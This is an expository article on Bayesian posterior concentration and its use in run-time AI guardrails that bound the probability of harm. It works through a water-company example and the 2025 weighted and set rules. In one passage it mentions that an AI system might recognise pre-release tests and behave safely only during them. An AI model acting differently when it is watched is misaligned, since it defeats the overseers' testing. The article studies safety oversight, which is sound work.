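# Posterior concentration and harm bounds for independent, identically distributed data

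## Theories, evidence and the probability of harm

A Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to each candidate explanation, and after every observation shifts probability towards the explanations that fit it better. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the right explanation is among the candidates, then under broad conditions the probability gathers on that explanation, or ever closer around it, as the data accumulate. This is called posterior concentration.

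Statisticians have studied posterior concentration for most of a century, but its use in AI safety is recent. Stopping an AI system from taking dangerous actions requires an estimate of how likely each action is to cause harm, and an estimate from a single model of the world is only as good as that model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to derive from many models a cautious estimate that, after enough data, does not fall below the true probability of harm.

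### Theories and evidence

Here, a theory is a complete probability distribution over observations that also assigns a probability of harm in each context. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent control the pressure in an old main. One theory is that the pipe is sound, and another is that it has a corroded joint. Each must assign a probability to every leakage reading the sensors could return and to the main bursting at each pressure the agent might propose. A general suspicion that the pipe is weak is not a theory in this sense because it doesn't specify these probabilities.

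The class is the set of theories the reasoner considers, and the true theory is the one whose distribution generates the data. Nobody has to know which theory is true, but the basic result assumes that it is in the class. This is a strong assumption, because people or their software chose the theories in the class.

Before any data arrive, each theory has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. The likelihood of a theory is the probability it assigns to the data that in fact came in. When the observations are independent, that is simply the product of the probabilities of the single observations, and Bayes' formula gives the posterior weight, the weight after seeing the data:

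P(τ | z₁, …, zₜ) = P(τ) × P(z₁ | τ) × P(z₂ | τ) × … × P(zₜ | τ) ÷ S

Here τ (tau) is a theory, z₁ to zₜ are the observations, and S is the sum of the same product over every theory in the class. Dividing by S makes the posterior weights add up to 1. S is often very hard to compute, but it cancels in the posterior odds, which are the posterior weight of one theory divided by that of another. Suppose a leakage reading has probability 0.4 if the pipe is sound and 0.2 if the joint is corroded. One such reading doubles the odds in favour of the sound pipe, and ten multiply them by 1,024, so the sound pipe ends up with more weight even if the corroded joint started with 1,000 times as much.

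In the formula, a theory gains or loses weight only through its fit to the observations, and its harm probabilities then count for more or less in the overall estimate. The company can therefore learn something about bursts from data that contain none. The weakness is that if two theories give every reading the same probability, their relative odds never change, even if they disagree widely about the danger.

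### Independent and identically distributed data

The product in the formula assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution (i.i.d.). This assumption is easier to violate than it looks.

Data from the pressure controller can be sampled so that they are independent and identically distributed. The controller follows a fixed policy, meaning an unchanging rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the company logs many separate runs that start in the same way. Each run is a chain of transitions, and each transition consists of a state of the system, the action the controller took and the state that followed. Neighbouring transitions in a run depend on each other, because one ends where the next begins. But if an engineer picks one transition at random from each run, the picks are independent of each other and all come from the same distribution.

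If the controller learns while operating, its data are no longer i.i.d. For example, it might try high pressures in the first month, find that they waste energy, and mostly stop using them. The sixth month's data then come from a different mixture than the first month's, so the data are not identically distributed. They are not independent either, because the controller's actions in the sixth month depend on what it observed in the first. This is a practical problem because people want to build agents that improve with experience. Even if the controller never changes, a pipe that corrodes during the study also violates the i.i.d. assumption.

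### Contexts, harm and guardrails

The context is the situation together with the proposed action. At the water company, for example, demand is low, the pressure is 5 bar, and the agent proposes raising it to 7. Harm is a yes-or-no event, such as a burst within a day of the change. Each theory assigns this event a probability in each context, and the probability under the true theory is the true harm probability. It need not be 0 or 1, since an engineer who knew the exact condition of the pipe might still put the chance of a burst at 2 per cent.

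Unlike bursts, most of the harms people worry about from AI are not easy to define. In his February 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio advised against having people label examples of harm, because a system could too easily overfit them. He wanted people to describe the harms in natural language and the AI to weigh every plausible interpretation of the description. The mathematics assumes that the event is already defined.

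A guardrail is a run-time check that blocks a proposed action when its estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (August 2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio contrasted this with testing a system before release. A failed test reveals a problem, but a system may pass every test only because the testers missed the dangerous case, or because it recognised the tests and behaved safely during them. A guardrail has the narrower task of judging one proposed action at a time.

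Underestimating the probability of harm is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate can lead the company to flood the street, while an overestimate can lead it to forgo a harmless change of pressure. The company therefore needs an upper bound, a number that the true probability of harm does not exceed.

### The committee

A cautious estimate of the probability of harm could come from a committee in which every member holds a theory that fits the data so far. One member is right, but nobody knows who. For each proposed action, every member states a probability of harm, and the committee adopts the highest.

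Suppose three committee members put the probability of harm at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. If one of them is right, the true probability is at most 0.20. If the threshold is 0.25, the committee can approve the action without settling who is right. This is useful because settling it might take years of data or be impossible.

The harm bound depends on which theories are considered. If the true theory is not among them, the highest probability of harm under any of them is not guaranteed to bound the true probability. A single theory that overestimates harm but happens to fit the data can also lead to almost every action being rejected. Adding more theories makes the first problem less likely but the second worse.

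Real evidence usually leaves each theory with a posterior weight, some large and some tiny, rather than sorting theories into those that fit and those that don't. Someone has to decide how much weight a theory needs to be taken into account.

### Two rules

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues offer two ways to bound the probability of harm. The weighted rule multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its harm probability, picks the theory with the largest product, and returns that theory's harm probability rather than the product. A theory that assigns a high probability to harm can be picked with modest weight, but not with almost none.

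The set rule gives the highest harm probability among the theories whose posterior weight passes a relative cut-off. It ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of all theories down to and including it. At α = 1 (and with no ties) only the heaviest theory remains, and more theories are included as α shrinks towards zero. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues devised this rule for data that need not be i.i.d., so it also works for i.i.d. data.

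Here are four invented theories about the main after some months of readings, with the probability of harm each assigns to raising the pressure from 5 bar to 7 bar.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pipe | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.0055 |
| Worn seals | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0300 |
| Corroded joint | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.0250 |
| Hairline crack | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0200 |

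The weighted rule picks worn seals, which has the largest product, and reports 0.10.

The set rule always keeps the heaviest theory, here the sound pipe. With α = 0.08, it also keeps worn seals, whose share of the running total is 0.30/0.85 ≈ 0.35, and the corroded joint, whose share is 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105. It drops the hairline crack, whose share is 0.05/1 = 0.05, which is below α. The rule gives 0.25, the highest harm probability among the three remaining theories.

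With a guardrail threshold of 0.20, the weighted rule lets the agent raise the pressure and the set rule stops it. If the pipe is sound or the seals are worn, both reported values are high enough. If the joint is corroded, the weighted rule's 0.10 is too low, and if there is a hairline crack, both values are too low. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that for i.i.d. data and a finite or countable class of theories, with positive prior weight on the true theory, the weighted rule underestimates the probability of harm only finitely many times, though the last underestimate may well come after four months of readings.

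The set rule's answer also moves a good deal with α. At 0.5 only the sound pipe is left and the rule reports 0.01. At 0.04 all four theories are in and it reports 0.40. (A guardrail could instead average the harm probabilities by posterior weight, which here gives about 0.08, but an average is not built to be an upper bound.)

### Where the result comes from

The mathematical core is Doob's theorem, which is much older than the interest in AI. Roughly, if the true theory is drawn at random from the prior, and different theories give different distributions, then with probability 1 the posterior concentrates on the truth. In the summer of 1948 the American probabilist Joseph Doob lectured at a colloquium in Lyon on applications of martingales, the mathematics of fair games. Locker (2009), in *Doob at Lyon*, recounts that the last part of the lecture dealt with "inverse probabilities", an old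 name for Bayesian inference, and that only the statistician C. R. Rao had questions afterwards, about whether the method could do without a prior. The proceedings appeared in 1949, so the theorem is dated to that year. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, writes that Doob's printed justification "was hardly even a sketch" and gives a complete proof.

Bengio's February 2024 post, which did not mention Doob, asked whether unlimited computing power would make it possible to build a provably safe AI. He proposed an AI that keeps track of all the hypotheses consistent with the data and refuses any action that a plausible hypothesis links to major harm. The hypotheses might be computer programs, with more prior weight on shorter ones. The AI would refuse an action if the joint probability of some hypothesis and harm, given the data, exceeded a threshold.

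That joint probability, shown in the last column of the table, is awkward to compare with a threshold because it can never exceed the hypothesis's own weight. If belief is spread evenly over a hundred hypotheses and every one of them assigns certain harm, each product is still only 0.01. The weighted rule, which appeared in the preprint that Bengio and six co-authors released in August 2024, uses the product to choose a theory but reports the harm probability itself, which a guardrail can compare with its threshold. The paper was published in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

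The "oracle" in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) is a device that returns exact posterior weights and harm probabilities on request. No such device exists for any problem of realistic size. One of the co-authors, announcing the preprint on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, expected readers to object that getting the oracle is the hard part, and agreed. The co-author described the aim as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to a formal proof of safety.

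The programme has since moved to LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal where Bengio is scientific director, and the guarantee has changed. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the guardrail compares acting with abstaining. It withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), for a harm probability p) by a set amount or more. The paper states its safety result relative to the posterior rather than the unknown true distribution, so the proof doesn't cover hazards for which the data contain no evidence. In its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The 2025 theorem makes a stronger claim in one respect, since it compares the reported value with the truth.

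### Three questions

The usefulness of that comparison in a given case depends on whether the reported value stays at or above the true harm probability, from what sample size it does so, and whether it converges to the true probability.

The weighted rule's theorem guarantees that some number of observations is enough, but it doesn't specify the number. A water company that must decide soon therefore can't tell from the theorem whether it needs fifty observations or fifty million.

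Convergence matters because a rule that always reported a harm probability of 1 would never underestimate harm but would be useless. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems because some simple theories might count harmless actions as harmful and still remain consistent with an arbitrarily large data set. If the pipe is sound and the reported value settles at 0.25 when the true probability of harm is 0.01, the bound holds every day of the year, but a guardrail with a threshold of 0.20 never lets the agent raise the pressure.

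## Three theories of one incident rate

With only three theories in the class, a reader can use a pocket calculator to compute the harm bound from the first observation onwards, including the period when it fails.

Suppose the water company first tries its pressure controller on a test rig. Each run ends either cleanly or in an incident, such as a surge that opens the relief valve. The runs are independent, and the chance of an incident is the same in each. The class contains three theories, with incident rates of 2, 10 and 30 per cent per run and prior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The company does not know that the true rate is 10 per cent, and its prior gives the 2 per cent theory, which is too optimistic, twice the weight of the true one.

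The harm here is an incident on the next run, so each theory's harm probability is its incident rate. In the corroded main example, the company had to learn about bursts indirectly, from leakage readings. Either rule can report only one of the three theories' rates, which are 2, 10 and 30 per cent. The true rate is 10 per cent, so a report of 2 per cent is too low to be a valid bound, 10 per cent is exact, and 30 per cent is valid but three times the true rate.

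### The log odds as a random walk

The posterior odds of the 10 per cent theory against the 2 per cent theory start at 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Each incident multiplies them by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each clean run multiplies them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore starts at −0.693, rises by 1.609 with each incident and falls by 0.085 with each clean run, so one incident offsets almost nineteen clean runs.

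Since the runs are independent and alike, so are the steps, and the log odds are a random walk. Under the true theory an incident happens one time in ten, which makes the average step

0.1 × ln(0.10/0.02) + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.98) ≈ 0.1609 − 0.0766 ≈ 0.084.

This average is the KL divergence of the 2 per cent theory from the true one, which is the true theory's mean log-likelihood advantage per observation over that rival. Wolpert points out in the lecture notes *Testing and Kullback-Liebler Divergence* that the divergence is positive for every rival that differs from the truth and that it is not symmetric. If the true rate were 2 per cent, the log odds would move toward the 2 per cent theory by an average of only 0.051 per run. Against the 30 per cent theory, an incident lowers the true theory's log odds by 1.099 and a clean run raises them by 0.251, for an average gain of about 0.116 per run.

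The prior sets only the starting point. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016), a paper on choosing the best of several options, splits the log ratio of posterior densities the same way, into the log ratio of the priors plus a random walk with drift. Here the drift takes about eight runs on average to offset the company's overly optimistic prior.

For a finite class, this is nearly a proof of posterior concentration without Doob's theorem. *Posterior concentration and fast convergence rates for generalized Bayesian learning* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) sketches the argument. By the law of large numbers, the log odds divided by the number of runs converge to the drift, so the odds of any one rival against the truth go to zero. With finitely many rivals, the sum of their odds also goes to zero, so the posterior probability of the true theory goes to one.

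The drift is an average over very uneven steps, with many small losses and a rare large gain. The standard deviation of a step is about 0.51, six times the drift. After 100 runs the log odds average 7.7, which is odds of about 2,300 to 1 for the truth. But their standard deviation is 5.1, so a result two standard deviations below the average means odds of about 11 to 1 against the truth.

How long does the company have to wait for the truth to dominate? Wolpert gives a formula for the expected number of observations until the posterior weight of a true theory passes 1 − ε when it has one rival:

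[ln(prior odds of the rival) + ln((1 − ε)/ε)] ÷ KL divergence.

If we set the 30 per cent theory aside and take prior odds of 2 for the 2 per cent theory and ε = 0.05, this is (0.693 + 2.944)/0.0843, or about 43 runs. The real average is somewhat higher, because the incident that takes the weight past 0.95 usually takes it well past. Since 43 runs is an average wait, a company that stops there can still have a very misleading record.

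### Eleven clean runs

The simplest misleading record has no incidents. The next table follows such a record from the first run and gives each rule's output, with a cut-off of α = 0.025 for the set rule.

| Runs, all clean | Chance of this | Weight of 2% theory | Weight of 10% theory | Weight of 30% theory | Weighted rule | Set rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.634 | 0.291 | 0.075 | 10% | 30% |
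| 5 | 59% | 0.737 | 0.241 | 0.023 | 10% | 10% |
| 11 | 31% | 0.833 | 0.163 | 0.003 | 2% | 10% |
| 35 | 2.5% | 0.975 | 0.0248 | under 0.001 | 2% | 2% |

The weighted rule does not switch to the 2 per cent theory in the first ten clean runs. After the eleventh, weight times harm is 0.833 × 0.02 = 0.01667 for that theory and 0.163 × 0.10 = 0.01633 for the true one, so the rule switches. The chance of eleven clean runs at a true rate of 10 per cent is 0.9 to the power 11, or 31 per cent. So in almost a third of cases, the company's guardrail after eleven runs understates the danger fivefold. This happens even though the true theory is in the class with a substantial prior, the data are i.i.d. and the arithmetic is exact.

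The set rule does better on the same record. The 10 per cent theory's share of the running total is 0.163/0.997 ≈ 0.164, far above the cut-off, so the rule gives 10 per cent. The true theory drops out of the set only if the first 35 runs are all clean, which has a probability of 2.5 per cent.

Both failures end quickly once an incident happens. If the twelfth run has one, the odds of the true theory rise fivefold, the three weights become 0.490, 0.480 and 0.030, and the weighted rule returns to 10 per cent. The set rule overshoots because the 30 per cent theory is now just above the cut-off, so one incident raises the report from 10 to 30 per cent. A small α protects against good luck but makes the report more likely to jump after bad luck.

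### How low the report can go

The failure after eleven runs was fivefold. Could it have been fiftyfold if the class had contained a more optimistic theory? The way the weighted rule chooses puts a limit on this. The chosen theory has the largest product of weight and harm, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's:

weight(chosen) × harm(chosen) ≥ weight(true) × harm(true).

Dividing by the weight of the chosen theory gives

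harm(chosen) ≥ harm(true) × weight(true) ÷ weight(chosen).

No weight exceeds 1, so at every sample size the weighted rule gives at least the true harm probability times the true theory's posterior weight. In the table's third row, this lower bound is 0.163 × 10 per cent, or 1.6 per cent, and the rule gives 2 per cent.

The inequality with both weights is more informative. If the report understates the harm by a factor of k, the chosen theory must have at least k times the posterior weight of the true one. The fivefold understatement therefore needed odds of at least 5. After ten clean runs the odds were 4.7, and the rule still chose the true theory. After eleven they were 5.1, which was enough for the understatement.

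A larger understatement of the harm requires more misleading data. Suppose the optimistic theory had put the rate at 0.1 per cent instead of 2, with the same prior. Reporting that rate would understate the harm a hundredfold, which takes odds of 100 to 1 against the truth. A record with no incidents would need 38 runs to produce those odds, and the chance of such a record is 1.8 per cent.

### How quickly failures become rare

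In the original example, the weighted rule reports 2 per cent only if the posterior odds of the 2 per cent theory against the true one reach 5. The prior odds are 2, so the data must be at least 2.5 times as probable under the wrong theory as under the true one. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017), a paper on the design of clinical studies, calls strong evidence for the incorrect hypothesis "misleading evidence" and gives a universal bound on its probability. At any fixed sample size, a likelihood ratio of k or more for the wrong hypothesis has probability at most 1/k.

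Under the true theory, the expected likelihood ratio of a rival is 1. For one run of the rig, the ratio is 0.2 with probability 0.1 and 0.98/0.9 with probability 0.9, so its expected value is 0.02 + 0.98 = 1. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its expected value with probability at most 1/k. Here k = 2.5, so the weighted rule fails with probability at most 40 per cent.

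At eleven runs, this bound of 40 per cent is fairly close to the exact figure of 31 per cent. But the bound is still 40 per cent at a million runs, because the expected likelihood ratio is 1 however many runs there are. The average is 1 only because a few extremely misleading records, each very improbable, have enormous ratios. Taking the square root of the ratio before averaging stops those records from dominating the average, which gives a bound that improves with data.

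For one run the expected square root is

ρ = √(0.10 × 0.02) + √(0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.0447 + 0.9391 ≈ 0.984.

This number is the Hellinger affinity of the two theories. It is 1 if the theories are identical and 0 if no observation is possible under both. One minus the affinity is the squared Hellinger distance, which *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026), a statistics paper, writes out for two yes-or-no rates in just this form. Since the runs are independent, the expected square root of the likelihood ratio after n runs is ρ to the power n, which does shrink. A likelihood ratio of 2.5 has a square root of 1.58, and Markov's inequality gives

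P(weighted rule reports 2 per cent after n runs) ≤ ρⁿ ÷ √2.5 ≈ 0.63 × 0.984ⁿ.

With unrounded figures this falls below 5 per cent at 157 runs.

*About the non-asymptotic behaviour of Bayes estimators* (Birgé, 2014) states the general inequality and applies it to a toy example with a finite or countable list of theories. With high probability, nearly all the posterior weight lies within a Hellinger distance of k/√n from the truth, where k does not depend on n but grows as the true theory's prior weight shrinks. If the list is finite, then once n is large enough, every rival lies outside that distance, so nearly all the weight is on the truth. The nearest rival on the rig is the 2 per cent theory, at a distance of √0.0161 ≈ 0.127.

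The weighted rule's report depends only on the number of incidents, so we can use the binomial distribution to calculate the exact chance of failure and see how loose the bound is.

| Runs | Exact chance that the weighted rule reports 2% | Bound from the affinity |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 31% | 53% |
| 31 | 17% | 38% |
| 51 | 10% | 28% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 12% |
| 157 | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The exact chance of failure stays below 5 per cent from 76 runs onward, about half the number the bound requires. Before that, it rises and falls. After 50 runs, the rule reports 2 per cent only if there was at most one incident, which has a probability of 3.4 per cent. After 51 runs, it also does so with two incidents, and the chance of failure triples to 10 per cent. A company that tested its guardrail at exactly 50 runs would overestimate its reliability.

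Large-sample approximations can understate the chance of misleading evidence too. The clinical design paper also gives an approximate upper limit on this chance over all alternatives, about 9 per cent for a ratio of 2.5. On the rig the chance is 31 per cent at eleven runs, because when incidents are rare, the distribution of their count over a short record is far from the bell curve that the approximation assumes.

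Any power between 0 and 1 works in the same argument as the square root, and the power that makes the per-run factor smallest defines a quantity called Chernoff information. *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Nielsen, 2022) describes it as the maximally skewed version of the distance that comes from the square root. An earlier paper, *Chernoff information of exponential families* (2011), notes that it gives the best achievable exponent for the error of a Bayesian decision between two hypotheses. On the rig the best power is about 0.44, which lowers the per-run factor from 0.98387 to 0.98362. Tuning the power to the 5 per cent target would save the company only one run out of 157. Most of the slack comes from Markov's inequality.

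The chance of failure falls by about 1.6 per cent with each run, although the log odds drift towards the truth at 0.084 per run. The drift describes a typical record, but failures come from records with unusually few incidents, which become rare at about a fifth of that rate. A sample size planned from the KL divergence alone will therefore be too small.

A similar calculation bounds the probability that the weighted rule reports too high a rate. The rule reports 30 per cent only if the data favour the 30 per cent theory over the true one, which requires incidents in more than 18.6 per cent of the runs. The affinity between those two theories is 0.967, so the probability of this is at most 0.967ⁿ, or about half a per cent at 157 runs. On this finite list the bound converges to the true value by equalling it, and at 157 runs the weighted rule reports exactly 10 per cent with a probability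 of at least 94 per cent.

### Larger classes

Suppose now that the class has M theories, that the true one has prior weight p, and that no rival's affinity with it exceeds ρ. A rival can cause a failure only if its harm probability is lower than the true one. The argument above then bounds its chance of being chosen by √(its prior weight ÷ p) × ρⁿ. There are at most M − 1 such rivals, and their prior weights add up to less than 1, so the square roots of those weights add up to at most √(M − 1). The total chance of failure is below a tolerance δ once

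n ≥ [ln(1/δ) + ½ ln((M − 1)/p)] ÷ ln(1/ρ).

For the rig with δ = 0.05 this gives 243 runs. That is more than the 157 found above because the formula ignores the harm probabilities, which would reduce the number of runs needed, and counts the 30 per cent theory as a threat. The company does not know which theory is true, so it should use the smallest prior weight, 0.1, and the largest affinity between any two theories, which is still 0.984. This gives 277 runs, a number the company can calculate before the first run.

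The number of runs needed grows slowly with the number of theories, because M and p appear only inside a logarithm. At this separation, the formula gives 240 runs for three equally weighted theories and 1,034 for a million. *A Fast Convergence Theory for Offline Decision Making* (2024), a paper on learning from logged data, proves a similar lemma, in which the class size M and the tolerance δ appear together as 2 ln(M/δ). *Polylogarithmic Sparsity of Randomly Reweighted NPMLEs for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a paper on mixtures of bell curves, uses the same steps for a finite grid of candidate distributions. It takes the expected square root of the likelihood ratio, applies Markov's inequality, and sums over the grid.

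The number of runs needed depends heavily on how far apart the theories are. If the optimistic theory put the rate at 9 per cent instead of 2, its squared Hellinger distance from the truth would fall from 0.0161 to 0.000145, and the formula would give about 27,000 runs instead of 243. (The logistic regression paper also proves that the squared distance between two rates is at least a quarter of their squared difference. This bound avoids square roots, but for 2 and 10 per cent it is about ten times too small, since rates near zero are easier to tell apart than their difference alone suggests.) A million theories of a single rate could not all be well separated, so in practice a larger class does need more data, because its closest pairs are harder to tell apart.

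The damage is small in those cases. Mistaking a 10 per cent rate for 9 per cent understates the harm by a tenth, and few guardrails depend on a difference that small, but the formula still counts it as a full failure. A company that only cares about understatements of, say, twofold or more can ignore every theory above 5 per cent when it looks for the closest rival.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues do not include this arithmetic in the paper that introduced the weighted rule. They give the log odds and their KL drift but say that they do not handle the rate of convergence. They add that the central limit theorem would give rates if the variances of the steps were finite and uniformly bounded over the theories. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave finite-sample corrections to their accuracy claims out of scope in their 2026 paper.

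### A guarantee for all sample sizes at once

The 5 per cent chance of failure for the 157 runs applies only at one sample size, fixed in advance. But a guardrail is in continuous use, and its owner may check the results after any run. Checking data as they accumulate and stopping at a convenient moment is a known source of false results in science. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56 per cent of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

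The company wants a bound on the chance that the guardrail is *ever* wrong. It helps to treat the likelihood ratio as a gambler's money, as Ramdas and colleagues do. The gambler believes the 2 per cent theory and bets accordingly, at odds set by the true theory. Every clean run multiplies his money by 0.98/0.90 ≈ 1.089, and every incident cuts it to a fifth. The game is fair, since the expected multiplier is 1, and he can never go into debt. If he starts with £1, he has £2.55 after eleven clean runs, which is the likelihood ratio of the 2 per cent theory against the truth.

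If he stops as soon as he has at least k pounds, his expected money is still at most one pound, because a stopping rule can't make a fair game profitable. If he reaches k pounds with probability q, his expected money is at least kq, so kq is at most 1. The probability that he *ever* reaches k pounds is therefore at most 1/k.

This is Ville's inequality. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) traces it to the 1939 thesis of the French mathematician Jean Ville, who brought martingales into probability theory as betting strategies. The bound 1/k is the same one that Markov's inequality gave for a single sample size, so extending the claim to every sample size does not weaken the bound.

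For the weighted rule, k is 2.5, so by the inequality the chance that it ever reports 2 per cent is at most 40 per cent. The exact chance, summed over when the first failure could occur, is 39 per cent. Of those 39 percentage points, 31 come from the case where the first eleven runs are all clean.

The set rule needs a statement about the true theory's posterior weight. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues look at 1 divided by that weight and prove that it does not increase over time in expectation. Ville's inequality then gives, for any δ:

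P(the true theory's weight ever falls below δ × its prior weight) ≤ δ.

A theory whose weight is at least α always passes the set rule's cut-off, because no running total exceeds 1. So if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in the set for ever with probability at least 1 − δ, and while it is there the report cannot understate the harm. With α = 0.025 and a prior weight of 0.3, this holds for any δ above 0.025/0.3 ≈ 0.083, so the chance that the set rule ever understates the harm is at most about 8.3 per cent.

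Using the odds against the true theory in place of 1 over its weight gives a slightly tighter bound. Wolpert shows for two hypotheses that the posterior weight of the true one ever falls to w with probability at most (prior odds against it) × w/(1 − w). The same calculation works for the rig, because the two wrong theories, averaged by prior weight, can be treated as a single hypothesis. The bound is then (0.7/0.3) × (0.025/0.975), or 6 per cent. The exact chance is about 5.0 per cent, and half of that comes from cases where the first 35 runs are all clean.

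| | Ever reports less than the truth: bound | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted rule | 40% | 39% |
| Set rule, α = 0.025 | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The same odds also limit the chance of a severe failure of the weighted rule. A k-fold understatement requires a rival theory with k times the true theory's weight, and the chance that this ever happens is at most (0.7/0.3)/k. If the class had the same priors but included much lower rates, the chance of a hundredfold understatement would be at most 2.3 per cent over the whole life of the guardrail.

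Wolpert contrasts this with the p-value, the usual measure in classical testing. Unlike the posterior weight of a true theory, the p-value of a true hypothesis is certain to fall below any positive threshold at some sample size if the statistician keeps collecting data, though this may take a very long time.

Ville's inequality does not require i.i.d. data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues state their result for data of any kind, and they show that no result this general can be much stronger. In their example, the rival and the true theory disagree only about the first observation. If that observation favours the rival, the true theory's weight drops and never recovers, because both theories predict all later observations equally well.

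On the rig, the true theory's weight always recovers. After 35 clean runs the set rule has dropped the true theory, but one incident raises its share from 0.025 to 0.11 and brings it back into the set. Because the draws are independent and the theories distinct, the expected square root of the gambler's money falls to 0.984 of its previous value with every run. The square root therefore behaves like the money in a losing game. Ville's inequality holds for losing games as well as fair ones and can be applied from any run, so the bound of 0.63 × 0.984ⁿ covers run n and every run after it. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, the weighted rule never understates the harm from run 157 onwards. The general formula for larger classes also extends to all later runs, with no change to the bound.

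### Setting the cut-off without knowing the truth

The guarantee for the set rule depends on the prior weight of the true theory, and the company cannot look that up. It knows all three prior weights but not which of them counts. With a cut-off of 0.025 the answer matters a lot. Suppose the true rate is 30 per cent, a theory to which the company gave a prior weight of only 0.1. Then five clean runs are enough to push the true theory out of the set, and even at that rate they happen 17 per cent of the time. Over all sample sizes the odds version of the bound allows a failure chance of 23 per cent. (The weighted rule does worse still. At a true rate of 30 per cent it understates the harm threefold after a single clean run, which has a probability of 70 per cent.)

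One solution is to assume the worst case and use the smallest prior weight in the class. For a 90 per cent guarantee whichever theory is true, α must then be below 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

A neater method compares each theory's posterior weight with its prior weight. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove that the ratio of prior to posterior at the true value is a martingale, and they keep every candidate whose ratio stays below 1/δ. With δ = 0.1, the company would keep the 2, 10 and 30 per cent theories while their weights stay above 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 respectively. The true theory stays in the set for ever with probability at least 90 per cent. After eleven clean runs this method gives 10 per cent, as the set rule does.

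Waudby-Smith and Ramdas test the idea on an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red, drawn one at a time without replacement. After 61 draws their sets for the two colours no longer overlap, and the experimenter may stop and declare green the majority with 95 per cent confidence, even though nobody had planned to stop at 61. Their guarantee holds for any prior that gives every candidate some weight. A prior close to the truth makes the sets narrow, and a bad one makes them wide but leaves them valid. Poorly chosen prior weights would therefore make a guardrail more cautious and slower to reach a conclusion, but would not invalidate it. The guarantee does not cover a prior that gives the truth zero weight, because no rule can keep a theory that never had any weight.

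The comparison can also be made without a prior. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes a 1970 method for building a confidence set, in which the statistician makes a new best guess before each observation and compares every candidate's likelihood with that of the running guesses. A candidate leaves the set when the guesses' likelihood is more than 1/δ times its own. Under the true theory, this ratio is again a fair game. How quickly the set narrows depends on how good the guesses are.

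Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also offer a bound that needs no set. It divides the largest product of weight and harm by δ times the true theory's prior weight. On the rig with δ = 0.1, the divisor is 0.03. After eleven clean runs, the bound on the harm probability is 0.0167/0.03, or 56 per cent, which is valid but hardly useful. More data make it worse, because as the weight gathers on the true theory, the product tends to 0.10 and the bound to 333 per cent. The paper warns that the divisor could push the bound far above 1 and recommends the set rule instead.

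The drawback of the smaller cut-off is moderate by comparison. If the true rate is 10 per cent, Wolpert's formula gives an average wait of roughly 22 runs before the 30 per cent theory drops below a cut-off of 0.025, and roughly 30 runs for a cut-off of 0.01. During those extra eight runs, a guardrail with a threshold of 20 per cent keeps blocking actions that it would allow if it used the true theory.

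## A countable list of theories and the 2025 theorem

The rig's three incident rates were guesses, and if the true rate were 7 per cent, none of them would be right. The company can reduce that risk by adding rates to the list, which can even be infinite. A class is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on with none left out. The fractions between 0 and 1 form a countable class, and so do all computer programs. Hutter (2007) argues in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that countable classes are large enough for both philosophical and computational purposes.

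The prior on an infinite list can't be uniform, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. The company could give the first theory a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so the twenty-first would get about one in two million.

The proof for a finite list also fails for an infinite one. It relies on each rival's odds against the truth going to zero, which makes their sum go to zero too. With infinitely many rivals, a different one could hold half the weight at each sample size. Each rival's weight would still go to zero, but the true theory's weight would never exceed one half. The 2025 theorem rules this out for i.i.d. data.

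### The theorem

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues assume that the class is finite or countable and that all its theories are distinct, so that any two of them give some observable event different probabilities. The true theory is in the class and has a prior weight above zero. The observations are independent draws from its distribution. Under these assumptions, Proposition 3.1 of their paper establishes that, with probability 1,

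(a) the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1 and the weight of every other theory tends to 0, and

(b) there is a number N such that the true theory has the largest posterior weight at every sample size from N onwards.

A result that holds "with probability 1" can still fail on some possible records. For example, a rig with a 10 per cent incident rate could in principle run for ever without an incident, but the probability of that is zero.

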